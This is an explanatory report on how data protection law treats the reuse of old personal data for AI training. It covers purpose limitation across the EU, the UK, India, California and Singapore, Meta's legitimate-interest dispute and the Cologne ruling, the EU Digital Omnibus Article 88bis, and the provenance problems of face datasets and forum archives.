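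Her first measure needs no personal data. Many films belong to several genres, so she divided the number of films that two genres share by the number in one of them. A result near 1 means that the service has already been recommending many of the "new" films. The overlap between animation and children's films was 0.79, which suggests that a service offering one could add the other. But adults without children might be surprised by recommendations for children's films. Children's films also had an overlap of 0.34 with adventure or comedy, and some films in those genres are unsuitable for children.

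Her second measure uses the ratings. She averaged each person's ratings in each genre, then used a rank correlation to calculate how closely people's preferences for two genres matched. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Drama and romance scored 0.73, and action and thrillers 0.63. This measure is closer to what customers want, but some people rate everything highly, which makes unrelated genres look similar.

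Neither measure is enough to settle the legal question, because the law does not set the score at which a purpose becomes compatible, so someone still has to choose it. Biega concludes that such figures can help the decision-maker but cannot replace them. She also argues that companies should repeat the test as their systems change, since a new algorithm or a different mix of users can surprise people even when the stated purpose stays the same.

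The travel site's plan is a much bigger change than a new film genre. Delivering messages and predicting the next word have no countable items in common. Biega suggests that a company should perhaps assume the purposes are incompatible when the task changes and nobody can devise a suitable measure. This is a cautious default, not an experimental result, but it agrees with the outcome of the five factors.

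She found a more basic obstacle in how companies word their purposes. Google's list for account holders included "Develop new services". If a company may collect data for a purpose that broad, almost nothing it does later counts as a new purpose, so the test rarely applies.

### Whether a developer can state its purpose in advance

Some critics think that purpose limitation is unsuited to machine learning. Biega and Finck quote several who made this argument before chatbots became popular. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, and the lawyer Yann Padova wrote in 2015 that innovation depends on processing data "without a pre-determined purpose". These critics reason that the value of a large dataset lies in patterns that nobody knew to look for, so a company that had to name its purpose first would never find them.

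The argument is stronger for general-purpose models, because even their developers cannot list everything the models will do. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy think tank, urged the ICO not to apply purpose limitation to such models. It proposed applying the principle only to organisations that fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular task) and deploy it.

Biega and Finck reply that the duty to specify a purpose is less of an obstacle than critics claim. For a streaming company, "improve user experience" is too vague a purpose, but "provide personalized video recommendations" would very likely satisfy regulators. Biega and Finck consider this a flaw in the law, since skilful drafting is enough to comply. The real limit is the requirement that later uses of the data be compatible with the original purpose. They also dispute the assumption that systems need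 ever more data, citing studies in which each addition to a dataset improved search, translation or image recognition by less than the one before.

The evidence about quantity applies only weakly to today's developers, because the researchers studied profiling and recommendations, and a company competing to build the best language model may pay a lot for a small improvement. But the researchers' distinction between the two duties answers much of the critics' case. A travel site may be unable to predict what its model will be able to do, but it can know that its members did not write their messages for that model. Uncertainty about future uses is a reason for the site to describe its purpose flexibly, but it does not excuse the site from asking what members expected.

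The think tank's proposal also has a practical flaw, because most of the personal data enters a model during pretraining. If purpose limitation applied only to later stages, the traveller's message would have shaped the model before anyone had to consider whether it belonged there.

CNIL accepts less precise purposes, but it considers "the development and improvement of an AI system" too broad. A developer of a general-purpose system must state the type of system, such as a large language model, and what it will technically be able to do. CNIL also encourages developers to describe the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, any excluded functions, and the conditions under which others may use the system. The travel site could write that it is building a language model that answers questions about destinations and bookings in four languages and cannot look up individual members. A guesthouse owner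 would learn something useful from that description, even though it leaves out much of what the model might do.

The ICO is stricter than CNIL in that it treats collecting scraped data, developing a generative model and developing an application based on that model as different purposes. A controller has to explain and justify each one. CNIL allows a developer that knows exactly how it will use its system to treat that use as the purpose of both development and deployment. Under the ICO's approach, the travel site would have to justify training the model separately from launching its assistant, and would need another justification if it later built a tool to help guesthouse owners vet their guests. The ICO also expects a developer to check compatibility before it reuses an existing training dataset for a second model.

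The ICO consulted on this analysis in 2024 and summarised the 46 responses in *Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle*. It counted 12 respondents, or 75%, as agreeing with its overall analysis, apparently out of the 16 who used its survey form. The creative industries, which benefit from a strict rule, sent the most responses of any sector. Developers and some law firms objected that they could not be explicit about open-ended uses. Some financial firms that use other companies' models feared that developers would fix the permitted uses before the firms could choose their own. Technology trade bodies argued that development and deployment are not really separate, because developers keep training models on what happens after release.

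The trade bodies have a point that conversations with a chatbot may later be used for training, but this makes the distinction more useful to the people concerned. Someone who asks a chatbot about Lisbon expects an answer, and may not expect the company to train its next model on the question. The ICO kept its position and said it would consider adding examples of sufficiently specific purposes to its guidance, as nearly everyone had asked.

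### How other countries treat a new purpose

Britain inherited the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten its test for new purposes. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 6(4) with Article 8A, which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the law firm Magrath. The five factors are almost unchanged. Parliament also stated outright that a compatible purpose does not by itself make a use lawful, and added a list of purposes that automatically count as compatible, such as responding to emergencies, detecting crime and collecting tax. Ministers can add to the list only to protect certain public interests, so they could not easily add commercial AI training.

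The British rules on research are looser in that research can qualify as scientific even if a company carries it out commercially, as the explanatory notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* make clear. They are tighter when a controller originally collected the data with people's consent. The controller then cannot rely on the presumption for research or on the five factors, and must generally ask for consent again. If the travel site had asked members in 2016 to consent to its storing their messages, it would now have fewer options than if it had relied on its contract with them. The rule protects people who were asked for consent, but it also gives companies a reason to rely on another legal basis instead of asking.

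India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires a company to get consent for a specified purpose unless its use appears on a closed list of "legitimate uses". The act has no compatibility test. The list includes medical emergencies, disasters, court orders, state benefits and some needs of employers, but not training a commercial model. The government published the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to prepare for the main duties. A closed list is easier to apply than five unweighted factors, but it rules out harmless changes of purpose that nobody thought to include.

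California's test depends mainly on what consumers expect. Under the regulations that implement the state's privacy law, a business's purposes must be consistent with the reasonable expectations of the people whose data it collects. The factors include the consumer's relationship with the business, the type and source of the data, and how clearly the business described its purposes. If a new purpose fails this test, the business needs consent. Clear notices matter more under this test than under Article 6(4), so a company that plainly announced AI training when it collected the data would have a strong case.

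Singapore has written the most specific rule about AI training. On 20 July 2026 its Personal Data Protection Commission issued guidelines on generative AI, which are advisory but interpret binding law. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that a general notice mentioning "new product development" is not enough to obtain consent for large-scale training. Scatter Lab relied on the same kind of phrase in South Korea, and Biega found one in Google's list. According to Xinhua's *Singapore requires consent for reuse of user data in GenAI development* (2026), a company that needs consent must tell users what data it will use, why and how, and how they can refuse or withdraw. Companies can use publicly available data without consent, but this exception may not cover pages behind a paywall or registration form.

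The travel site would probably get these answers:

| Place | Training on private messages | Training on public reviews |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Incompatible, so it needs consent | Compatible for a travel assistant, with a legal ground |
| United Kingdom | As in the EU | As in the EU, unless it first collected the reviews on the basis of consent |
| India | Needs consent | Outside the law where reviewers published their own data |
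| California | Needs consent, unless members could reasonably expect training | Mostly outside the law, as publicly available information |
| Singapore | Needs consent after a notice about AI, unless an exception applies | No consent needed if anyone can read the reviews freely |

The rules vary between jurisdictions much more for reviews than for messages. In India and California, a reviewer who publishes something about herself largely gives up the law's protection for it, whatever a company later does with it. In Europe the review remains her personal data, so although the site can train a travel assistant on it, it has to justify each further purpose.

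## Legitimate interest and the European dispute over Meta

Any company that trains AI models on personal data in the EU needs a legal ground, including a travel site that trains an assistant on its old reviews. Few developers want to ask hundreds of millions of people for consent, since most would ignore the request. Developers usually rely on legitimate interest, which lets a company use personal data without consent when it has a good enough reason and the harm to the people concerned is not too great. Meta relied on legitimate interest to train AI models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, some of them well over a decade old.

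### The three steps

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which the board finalised on 10 November, set three conditions for relying on legitimate interest. A company must meet all three, and it must assess and document whether it does before it starts processing data.

The company first needs an interest that is lawful, clearly articulated, and "present and effective". The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2024 that making money can qualify. A company that stores old messages in case they become useful would probably fail this test, because its interest is still speculative.

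The use of personal data must also be necessary. If the company could reasonably achieve the same thing just as effectively in a less intrusive way, it must do that instead. For example, a developer that could teach its model Portuguese equally well from novels and parliamentary debates would not need people's holiday posts.

Finally, the company must weigh its interest against the interests and rights of the people whose data it would use. It has to consider how the use could affect them, whether they could reasonably expect it, and what safeguards would reduce the harm. If their interests and rights outweigh the company's interest, it cannot go ahead.

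This balancing resembles the compatibility test, which also considers expectations, consequences and safeguards. But the balancing includes the company's own interest, which the compatibility test leaves out. A strong enough interest can therefore justify the use even if people never expected their data to be used that way.

Article 21 of the GDPR also gives people the right to object to the use of their data. They must give reasons relating to their particular situation, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. The right is unconditional only for direct marketing, such as advertising emails.

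### How the EDPB applied the test to training

Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) is its main privacy regulator. In September 2024 the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board how the GDPR applied to AI models, and the board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December. The opinion also covers problems that arise after a developer has trained a model unlawfully.

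The opinion accepts that building a chatbot can be a legitimate interest. To assess necessity, it says developers should consider whether they could use less personal data or replace it with anonymised or synthetic data (artificial examples made to resemble real ones). A developer cannot justify using a whole archive merely by showing that a larger corpus is better.

According to the opinion, what people expect depends on the particular service. Relevant factors include whether the data was public, people's relationship with the company, their privacy settings, and whether they knew their data was online. Mentioning AI training in a privacy policy is not necessarily enough to make people expect it. The opinion also suggests safeguards, including a right to object without giving a reason and a delay between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to object.

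The opinion does not analyse whether training is compatible with the original purpose, or how the rules on sensitive data apply. Both questions matter a great deal for old data. A company could follow all of the opinion's advice on legitimate interest and still break the law on either point.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, published in July 2026, apply the same three conditions to developers that scrape websites and recommend leaving out sites that clearly oppose scraping. Under the guidelines, a developer may not have to inform people individually if this would take disproportionate effort. This exception is realistic for a developer that scrapes billions of pages, but people who do not know that a company has their data are unlikely to object.

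### Meta's plan, pause and restart

Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it wanted to train its language model on data from adult users in Europe. On 10 June it announced that training would begin on 26 June. The privacy group noyb, which the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded, had already filed complaints in 11 European countries. The DPC also raised concerns, and Meta postponed the plan within days.

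After the EDPB's opinion, Meta submitted a revised plan to the DPC. The DPC consulted other European regulators and made further recommendations. Meta added measures including an objection form and software to remove some identifying details. The DPC did not forbid the training, but told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked.

On 14 April 2025, Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI models on European adults' public posts, comments, photos and videos, and on what people wrote to its AI assistant, but not on private messages between friends. It notified users in its apps and by email, and explained in the email that the data included everything they had shared publicly since creating their accounts.

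The objection form was also easier to use than in 2024, when Meta asked people to explain how the training affected them. In 2025 Meta promised to honour every objection, including those it had already received, which went further than Article 21 requires.

### The arguments of Meta and noyb

Meta argued that a model for Europeans has to learn how Europeans write, including their dialects, local knowledge and humour, and that novels and official documents contain little of this. It said it was using only posts that were already public, and that people could object or change their settings. Meta also pointed out that other AI companies had trained on scraped European data without giving people a comparable choice.

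The argument about language is plausible, particularly for smaller languages with little text online, but it doesn't show that Meta needed posts from everyone who didn't object. In May 2025 noyb threatened Meta with an injunction and argued that the company should ask users to opt in. noyb thought Meta would have enough text to learn Europe's languages even if only a tenth of its users agreed. Those volunteers would not be typical of all users, but there would still be tens of millions of them.

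noyb also relied on a 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that Meta could not use legitimate interest to show people personalised adverts without their consent. If advertising did not justify using people's data, noyb reasoned, a far more open-ended use could hardly do so. The comparison is imperfect, because personalised advertising builds a profile of each user, while training mostly does not single anyone out. But an advertising profile can be deleted, and noyb doubted that Meta could correct or erase a person's data in a trained model.

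Few users may have wanted the AI training that Meta's opt-out assumed they would accept. In a survey of about 1,000 German users that noyb commissioned in 2025, 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training. noyb was a party to the dispute, but the gap between that 7% and all the users who did not object is too large for the survey's wording to explain.

### The Cologne ruling on old posts

Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation for the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, took Meta to court before noyb did. On 12 May 2025 it asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training before it began. The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the request the next day. Because these were urgent proceedings, Meta only had to show that its version of the facts was more likely than not.

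The court quickly accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant that could plan a holiday, draft a text and understand regional customs. On necessity, the consumer organisation suggested training on synthetic or anonymised data, or only on people's conversations with Meta's AI. It also argued that Meta should justify each piece of data. The court found no reliable alternative, and thought that requiring a justification for every post would make training impossible.

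Meta's case was weaker on users' expectations. The court found that users could reasonably expect AI training only for what they posted from 26 June 2024, the start date given in Meta's first announcement. Before then, many people had not known what training a model involved, and it went far beyond the product improvements they might have expected. The court gave no weight to other companies' scraping, because an industry's possibly abusive practices do not determine what people may expect. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, told the court that he would set the date later, at 27 May 2025.

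The court still ruled for Meta on the old posts. Users could keep them out of the training data by objecting or by making them private, and the court gave great weight to Meta's interest. It cited the EU's AI Act, whose introduction states the aim of making Europe a world leader in trustworthy AI. It thought that banning the use of the posts would undermine the core of what Meta was trying to do.

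This reasoning relies heavily on the objection form. The court considered six weeks long enough and the form simple enough for an average user. But the opt-out, like LinkedIn's, works worst for posts by people who had stopped using the service. These people were among the least likely to see the notice, and their posts most needed the opt-out because they had the least reason to expect AI training.

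The court barely considered purpose limitation, because the consumer organisation had concentrated on other arguments. It rejected the view of some legal writers that Article 6(4), which contains the compatibility test, is a permission to reuse data for training, and noted that Meta had not relied on the article. It did not apply the test's factors to decide whether training was compatible with the purpose for which Meta had collected a post in 2010.

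Meta might have struggled with that test. Its users had made their posts public, like the travel site's reviews, but had mostly written them for friends and followers. Meta was also building a general-purpose model. At the hearing, Fuchs similarly distinguished AI that improves an existing service from a separate model that anyone can use. Meta's strong interest in training would not have helped it pass the test.

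### People who could not object

Suppose a woman who has never had a Facebook account appears in her cousin's public wedding photos, with her name in the caption. She has no account settings to change, and Meta's form gives her no reliable way to keep the post out of the training data, so only her cousin can do that. The court recognised this problem and added that schools, nurseries, clubs and companies could not object for their accounts at all, although those accounts might contain pictures of children.

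The court still thought the likely harm was small, because the posts were already public and searchable, Meta had removed some identifying details, and a fact that appears only once in a huge corpus will probably not reappear in a model's answers. Meta also told the court that it would leave data that people asked it to delete out of future training, so the information would gradually fade from its models.

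This is fairly convincing for one wedding photo. It is weaker for a local politician or a teacher whom many people mention, because a model is more likely to memorise facts that appear repeatedly in its training data. The woman in the photo would also have to learn that the post existed before she could ask Meta to leave it out.

### Sensitive data

The court was certain that Meta's training data would include sensitive data, such as people's health or religion, which the GDPR generally bans companies from using. The Court of Justice had held that if a company collects a dataset as a whole, a single piece of sensitive data in it can bring the entire dataset under the ban.

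The Cologne court found that users who had posted about their own illness or religion on a public account were covered by the exception for information that people have clearly made public. The court could not apply the exception to what those users had posted about others, because nobody can give up another person's protection.

The Cologne court let Meta use those posts by applying a rule about search engines. In 2019, the Court of Justice had decided that a search engine does not have to check every page for sensitive data in advance, and that its duties begin when someone asks it to remove a result. The Cologne court reasoned that the ban on sensitive data likewise applies to untargeted AI training only after the person concerned asks the company to remove the data. Otherwise, it thought, nobody could train a large model in Europe, which the lawmakers who wrote the AI Act could not have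 wanted.

The analogy is seriously flawed because a search engine can comply with a request by removing the link, but deleting a post from a corpus does not undo a model's training on it. The court admitted that data could be removed from a model only to a limited extent, but relied on the low risk of harm. It also acknowledged that the Court of Justice might have to decide the point if the case went to full proceedings.

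### Combining data from Facebook and Instagram

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that restricts gatekeepers, very large platforms that many businesses need to reach customers. Article 5(2) bars gatekeepers from combining personal data from one of their core services with data from another without the user's consent. Meta, a gatekeeper, was putting posts from Facebook and Instagram into one training dataset.

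The Cologne court held that this was not "combining" in the legal sense. In its view, the ban covers deliberately linking one person's Facebook data with the same person's Instagram data, for example to build an advertising profile. Meta was mixing fragments of posts from both services without matching them to individuals. The court added that the law's provision for consent makes more sense if the data belongs to one user, who can agree to the link.

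The court acknowledged that some German scholars read the ban more broadly. Their reading suits a competition law better, because the DMA is meant to stop gatekeepers from gaining an advantage that smaller rivals cannot match, and a company with two huge archives gains one whether or not it links the accounts. The court had seen only extracts from a European Commission decision that supported its narrower reading, and the urgent timetable left it no time to consult the Commission.

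### After the ruling

The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the dismissal convincing. The ruling was final in the urgent proceedings, although heise online's *Urgent decision* notes that the parties could still bring a full case. It was therefore a cautious, preliminary decision that did not bind courts elsewhere in Europe.

Shortly before the hearing, Fuchs had started his own urgent proceedings to stop Meta from training on Germans' data for at least three months, according to press reports cited in Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025). He dropped them after the ruling so that European regulators could take a common approach, and Meta started training as planned. In August 2025, another German court, in Schleswig, rejected an application by the Dutch foundation SOMI to stop Meta. The court held that the matter was not urgent enough for an injunction, so it did not have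 to decide whether the training was lawful.

The delay in reaching a full decision favoured Meta. If a court rules years later that the company should not have used the posts, it can order changes to future training, but models already trained on them may be in use worldwide. By late 2025 the dispute had also reached the European Commission, which proposed writing legitimate interest for AI into the GDPR itself.

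### From Article 88c to Article 88bis

In November 2025, the Commission published its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws. Its proposed Article 88c would have recognised developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest, while keeping the necessity and balancing steps. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* explains that companies would also have had to limit the data they used, be transparent, and give people an unconditional right to object.

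Europe's data protection authorities supported such a change if it came with safeguards, but national governments at first rejected it. Agence Europe (2026) reports that in its draft of 15 April, the Council of the EU, which represents those governments, explicitly opposed adding Article 88c.

Reports of the next draft, dated 21 May, seemed to contradict each other. Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*, described new language allowing AI companies to rely on legitimate interest, while Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the same draft deleted that basis. IVSZ's later *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) may explain the difference. It complained that Article 88c was gone and that the Council had moved the recognition of legitimate interest into a recital,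 one of the explanatory paragraphs before a law's binding articles. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no rules.

Denmark was also dissatisfied. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), it cited the removal of Article 88c as one reason it saw little real simplification left for AI.

In September, under Ireland's presidency, the Council put the rule back into a binding article, now numbered 88bis. ETUCE, a European federation of teachers' unions, objected in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the leaked draft omitted the Commission's safeguards on children, data minimisation, transparency and objections. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that some governments asked for a right to object, and that the presidency added one shortly before the final vote.

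| Draft | Legitimate interest for AI | Right to object |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, November 2025 | Binding Article 88c | Unconditional |
| Council, April 2026 | No special rule | Existing Article 21 |
| Council, May 2026 | Recital only | Existing Article 21 |
| Council, September 2026 | Binding Article 88bis | No special mention |
| Council, October 2026 | Binding Article 88bis | Reference to Article 21 |

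The Council agreed its negotiating position, document ST 14756/26, on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Not all of them did so because of privacy concerns. Estonia, with Bulgaria and Latvia, had objected to a special rule for one technology in an otherwise technology-neutral law, and Germany had wanted to exempt some companies from the GDPR altogether.

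### What Article 88bis would change for old data

Article 88bis would mainly make the first step, establishing a legitimate interest, safer for developers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, summarises it as allowing companies to process personal data for developing and operating AI on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). Many companies already do this, but critics can argue that AI training does not qualify. The article would remove that argument, but companies would still have to balance their interest against those of the people whose data they process, because Article 6(1)(f) requires it.

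A company could invoke this ground for data of any age, whether a wedding photo from 2010 or a post from last week. Age would still matter in the balancing, since people posting in 2010 had less reason to expect AI training, but the Cologne ruling shows that a company can overcome this with an objection form.

The compatibility test would still apply, because Article 88bis concerns only the legal ground for using data. The travel site could rely on legitimate interest more confidently for its public reviews, but its private messages would still probably fail the compatibility test. Regulators and courts might wrongly treat a lawful interest in AI as enough to establish compatibility, as nearly happened in the Cologne case.

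Two other parts of the Council's text would matter for old archives. One is an exception for sensitive data that ends up in a training corpus incidentally. Companies could not set out to collect such data, and would have to delete any they found. If they could not delete it, they would have to keep it out of the model's answers and away from other companies. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the exception in an earlier draft did not cover what people type into a chatbot. The exception is looser than the GDPR's present wording, but a company that found sensitive data would have to act without being asked, whereas the Cologne court allowed Meta to wait for a request.

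The other part concerns pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Such data would not count as personal data for a recipient that cannot identify the people behind the codes. If a European airline sold its coded emails to an AI developer, the developer might argue that the GDPR did not apply to it, so it needed neither a legitimate interest nor a compatible purpose. The history of the Enron emails suggests that this argument should often fail, but a regulator would have to prove for each archive that the developer could identify the people in it.

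### "Virtually no restrictions"

Two days after the vote, noyb's *AI* (2026) claimed that large technology companies could use all the personal data they had collected over decades "with virtually no restrictions", as long as the use involved AI. It called the change "digital expropriation" and said the text automatically assumed that companies' interests were overriding.

This reading of the wording is wrong. A company would still have to show that it needed the data and that people's interests did not outweigh its own. The limits on sensitive data, the purpose limitation rule and the rest of the GDPR would also still apply. noyb also wrongly said that Germany had supported the text in the vote.

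noyb is on firmer ground about the safeguards. It points out that the articles the Council cites, including Article 21, already apply without the reference. Cornelißen reads the text as extending the right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground, which would be a real addition for companies that rely on a contract, for example. For companies that rely on legitimate interest, however, the reference changes little. They would have to consider objections based on a person's particular situation, whereas the Commission would have required them to accept every objection. The Council has therefore made the right weaker than in the original proposal, and weaker than the form Meta already offers.

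*The Digital Omnibus and AI*, published on the website ztfr.eu, argues that Article 88c would clarify the law without transforming it, and that objecting becomes largely theoretical once a model has learned from the data. An objection can still keep a post out of the next model. The most useful safeguard would therefore be a duty to give people clear notice and enough time to object before training begins. This was among the protections that ETUCE found missing in September.

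ETUCE also makes a better version of noyb's argument. It warns that if a law names AI development as a legitimate interest, courts may presume that AI has great value to society and give less weight to the interests of the people whose data is used. The Cologne court has already given Meta's interest extra weight because of a recital about European leadership in AI, and a binding article would probably have more influence than a recital. The restrictions would still exist, but a platform with an objection form could expect to satisfy them more often.

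### Where Parliament stands

Article 88bis cannot become law until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text. Two members are leading the work in Parliament. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, says she will accept no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, wants real deregulation and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

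In June 2026 Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the draft largely kept the safeguards for people's rights that an earlier draft had proposed. Other members then submitted more than 1,500 amendments. The final negotiations with the Council and the Commission can begin only after Parliament settles its position, which it plans to do in February 2027.

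Some of the people who would have to apply the new rule are also sceptical. In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector, 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*). Parliament could meet much of that concern without requiring consent by restoring the unconditional right to object and making companies honour it for people who have no account. The woman in the wedding photo could then keep her name out of the next model, but only if she knew she could object.

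## Recording where training data came from

People can object to AI training on their data only if they can find out that a developer has it. To find out, they need provenance records, which document where a dataset came from, how it has changed, and which licences and conditions apply to it. The history of one photo collection shows how even carefully kept records can become ineffective.

### From Flickr to face recognition

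Suppose a father uploaded a photo of his daughter's birthday party to Flickr, a photo-sharing site then owned by Yahoo, in 2007 so that her grandparents could see it. Flickr let users attach a Creative Commons licence, a standard licence that lets strangers reuse a work under certain conditions. The father chose one that required people to credit him and prohibited commercial use. He could later delete the photo or make it private.

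In 2014 Yahoo released YFCC100M, a collection of 99.2 million photos and 0.8 million videos that people had uploaded to Flickr under Creative Commons licences. It listed each item's uploader, licence, title, tags and web address (Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues, *YFCC100M*, 2015). About 32% of the items were licensed for commercial use. Yahoo wanted the collection to serve many kinds of research and suggested many topics, including face recognition.

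At first Yahoo distributed only the list. If the father deleted his photo, anyone who had not yet downloaded it would find a dead link. Yahoo then began copying the photos to cloud storage to keep the collection "accessible and intact for years to come". The copies made it easier for researchers to repeat each other's experiments, but they also meant that deleting a photo from Flickr no longer removed it from the collection.

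Researchers at the University of Washington used Yahoo's photo collection, YFCC100M, to build MegaFace, a test of whether software could pick out a known person among up to a million strangers. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *The MegaFace Benchmark* that the collection "was not created with face analysis in mind". Their program went through half a million Flickr accounts in turn, taking one photo with a large enough face from each before going back for a second. It gathered about a million photos of some 690,000 people. Google and the Russian company NtechLab were among the first to have their software tested. The researchers described their aim as a public dataset "free of licensing restrictions", although roughly two-thirds of the photos in YFCC100M carried noncommercial licences.

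In 2019, IBM used the same collection to build Diversity in Faces, a dataset it hoped would make face recognition fairer. Older datasets were badly unbalanced. In one of the best known, 77% of the faces were male and 81% had lighter skin. *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019) describes how IBM checked that each Flickr link still worked and that the photo had a Creative Commons licence before downloading it. Software took measurements of nearly a million faces, including the distances between features, facial symmetry and skin colour, and estimated each person's age and gender.

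| Step | Licence | Stated purpose | How the uploader could withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | Chosen by the uploader | Sharing photos | Delete the photo or make it private |
| YFCC100M (2014) | Listed for each photo | Research of many kinds | Delete the photo before anyone copied it |
| MegaFace (2015) | Treated as permission to release the photos for research | Testing face recognition | Deleting it from Flickr did not affect the copies |
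| Diversity in Faces (2019) | Checked once, before download | Fairer face recognition | Email IBM a link to the photo |

IBM's process for removing photos from its dataset was hard to use. NBC News reported in March 2019 that people had to send IBM links to the photos they wanted removed, but IBM had not published a list of the photos in the dataset. Later that year, *The New York Times* found that MegaFace included photos of two siblings that their mother had posted on Flickr in 2005. The University of Washington has since stopped distributing MegaFace.

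A Creative Commons licence covers only the photographer's copyright. The researchers could reasonably say that the uploaders had invited reuse, but the father's licence could not give his daughter's permission for a company to measure her face. Yahoo's record of uploaders and licences was unusually good, and IBM could still follow it five years later, but nobody had recorded whether the people in the photos agreed to the reuse.

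### Datasets that outlive their retraction

Withdrawing a dataset does not necessarily stop people from using it. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied three datasets: Labeled Faces in the Wild, which contains photos from news sites; MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity photos; and DukeMTMC, video recorded on Duke University's campus. The creators of the last two withdrew them in April 2019, after critics objected to how they had collected the images and who was using them.

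The researchers sampled 946 papers that cited these datasets or their derivatives, meaning altered versions and models trained on them. The sample covered about a fifth of the papers citing each withdrawn dataset. Peng read the sampled papers to see which had used the data. In the sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or a derivative 54 times, and DukeMTMC or a derivative 73 times. These are minimum figures, because the researchers could not find every derivative and did not study use outside published research.

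Copies made by other people explain much of this. Two public archives still offered all of MS-Celeb-1M. The researchers could not find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, but two derived datasets still contained its images.

When Microsoft took down the MS-Celeb-1M website, it also removed the dataset's licence, which banned commercial use and redistribution. Anyone who found a copy of the photos afterwards could no longer read the official conditions. Of 21 repositories offering models trained on the photos, only three kept the restriction to noncommercial research. In an online discussion quoted by Peng and colleagues, one developer said nearly everyone assumed that data licences did not cover trained models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". The researchers call their evidence of commercial use anecdotal, but it is easy to check that the other 18 repositories omit the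 restriction.

The creators also gave users little reason to stop. Microsoft said it had removed its dataset because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking research ethics rules, but not through the dataset's official channels. A permanent page with the old licence and the reason for the retraction would have taken almost no work, and conference reviewers could have pointed authors to it.

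### Writing a datasheet for an old forum

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard form for such information in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain in writing why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what others may use it for, and who maintains it. They must also say whether data about people came from those people directly or through someone else, a question that *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reproduces. Other questions cover whether people knew about the collection, consented to it, and could later withdraw their consent.

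These questions are easiest to answer while collecting the data. Suppose the owner of the diabetes forum fills in a datasheet in 2026, before licensing the archive to a developer. The forum opened in 2006 and changed its software in 2014. The new software kept the posts but not the record of which terms each member had accepted.

| Question | The owner's answer in 2026 | Can the owner still find out more? |
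|---|---|---|
| Why did you create the dataset? | To let patients advise each other. Nobody meant it to be a dataset. | No need |
| What does it contain? | 1.2 million posts, mostly about members' health and sometimes about their relatives' | Partly, since software would miss some of the relatives |
| When did you collect it? | From 2006 to 2026 | Yes, each post has a date |
| Did people consent to this use? | Members accepted terms that let the forum display their posts. For older members, no record shows which version. | No |
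| Can they withdraw? | Members can delete posts, but many old email addresses no longer work. | Only by reaching them |
| Who has used the data already? | Crawlers have copied the public threads, but the server logs go back only two years. | No |
| What should nobody use it for? | Setting insurance premiums or identifying members | The owner can decide now, but cannot bind people who already have copies |

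The owner can reconstruct facts about the posts much more easily than facts about the permission to use them. An old copy of the forum's terms may survive in the Internet Archive, but it would not show whether the nurse who wrote in 2009 had read them. Writing "unknown" beside consent would be better than guessing, because a developer could not then honestly claim to have bought data from people who agreed.

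*Datasheets for Datasets* acknowledges that dataset creators cannot anticipate every use and that filling out datasheets takes work. A university laboratory releasing a new collection can manage that work, but the owner of an old forum has less reason to do it, because an honest datasheet may lower the price of the forum's data.

### Auditing licences

People who find a dataset online usually rely on the licence shown beside it. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, tested whether those licences were reliable. Legal and AI experts audited 44 collections containing 1,858 text datasets that developers used in post-training. They traced each dataset to its sources, looked for the licence its creators had chosen, and compared it with the licence shown on popular hosting sites.

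In the audit, dataset hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. These mistakes can easily build up as people combine datasets, because each new compiler copies the last one's label. A developer could therefore check every licence on a hosting site and still break the creators' conditions. The audit covered post-training data, whose creators are often identifiable researchers. Nobody could trace a pretraining corpus of billions of web pages by hand in the same way.

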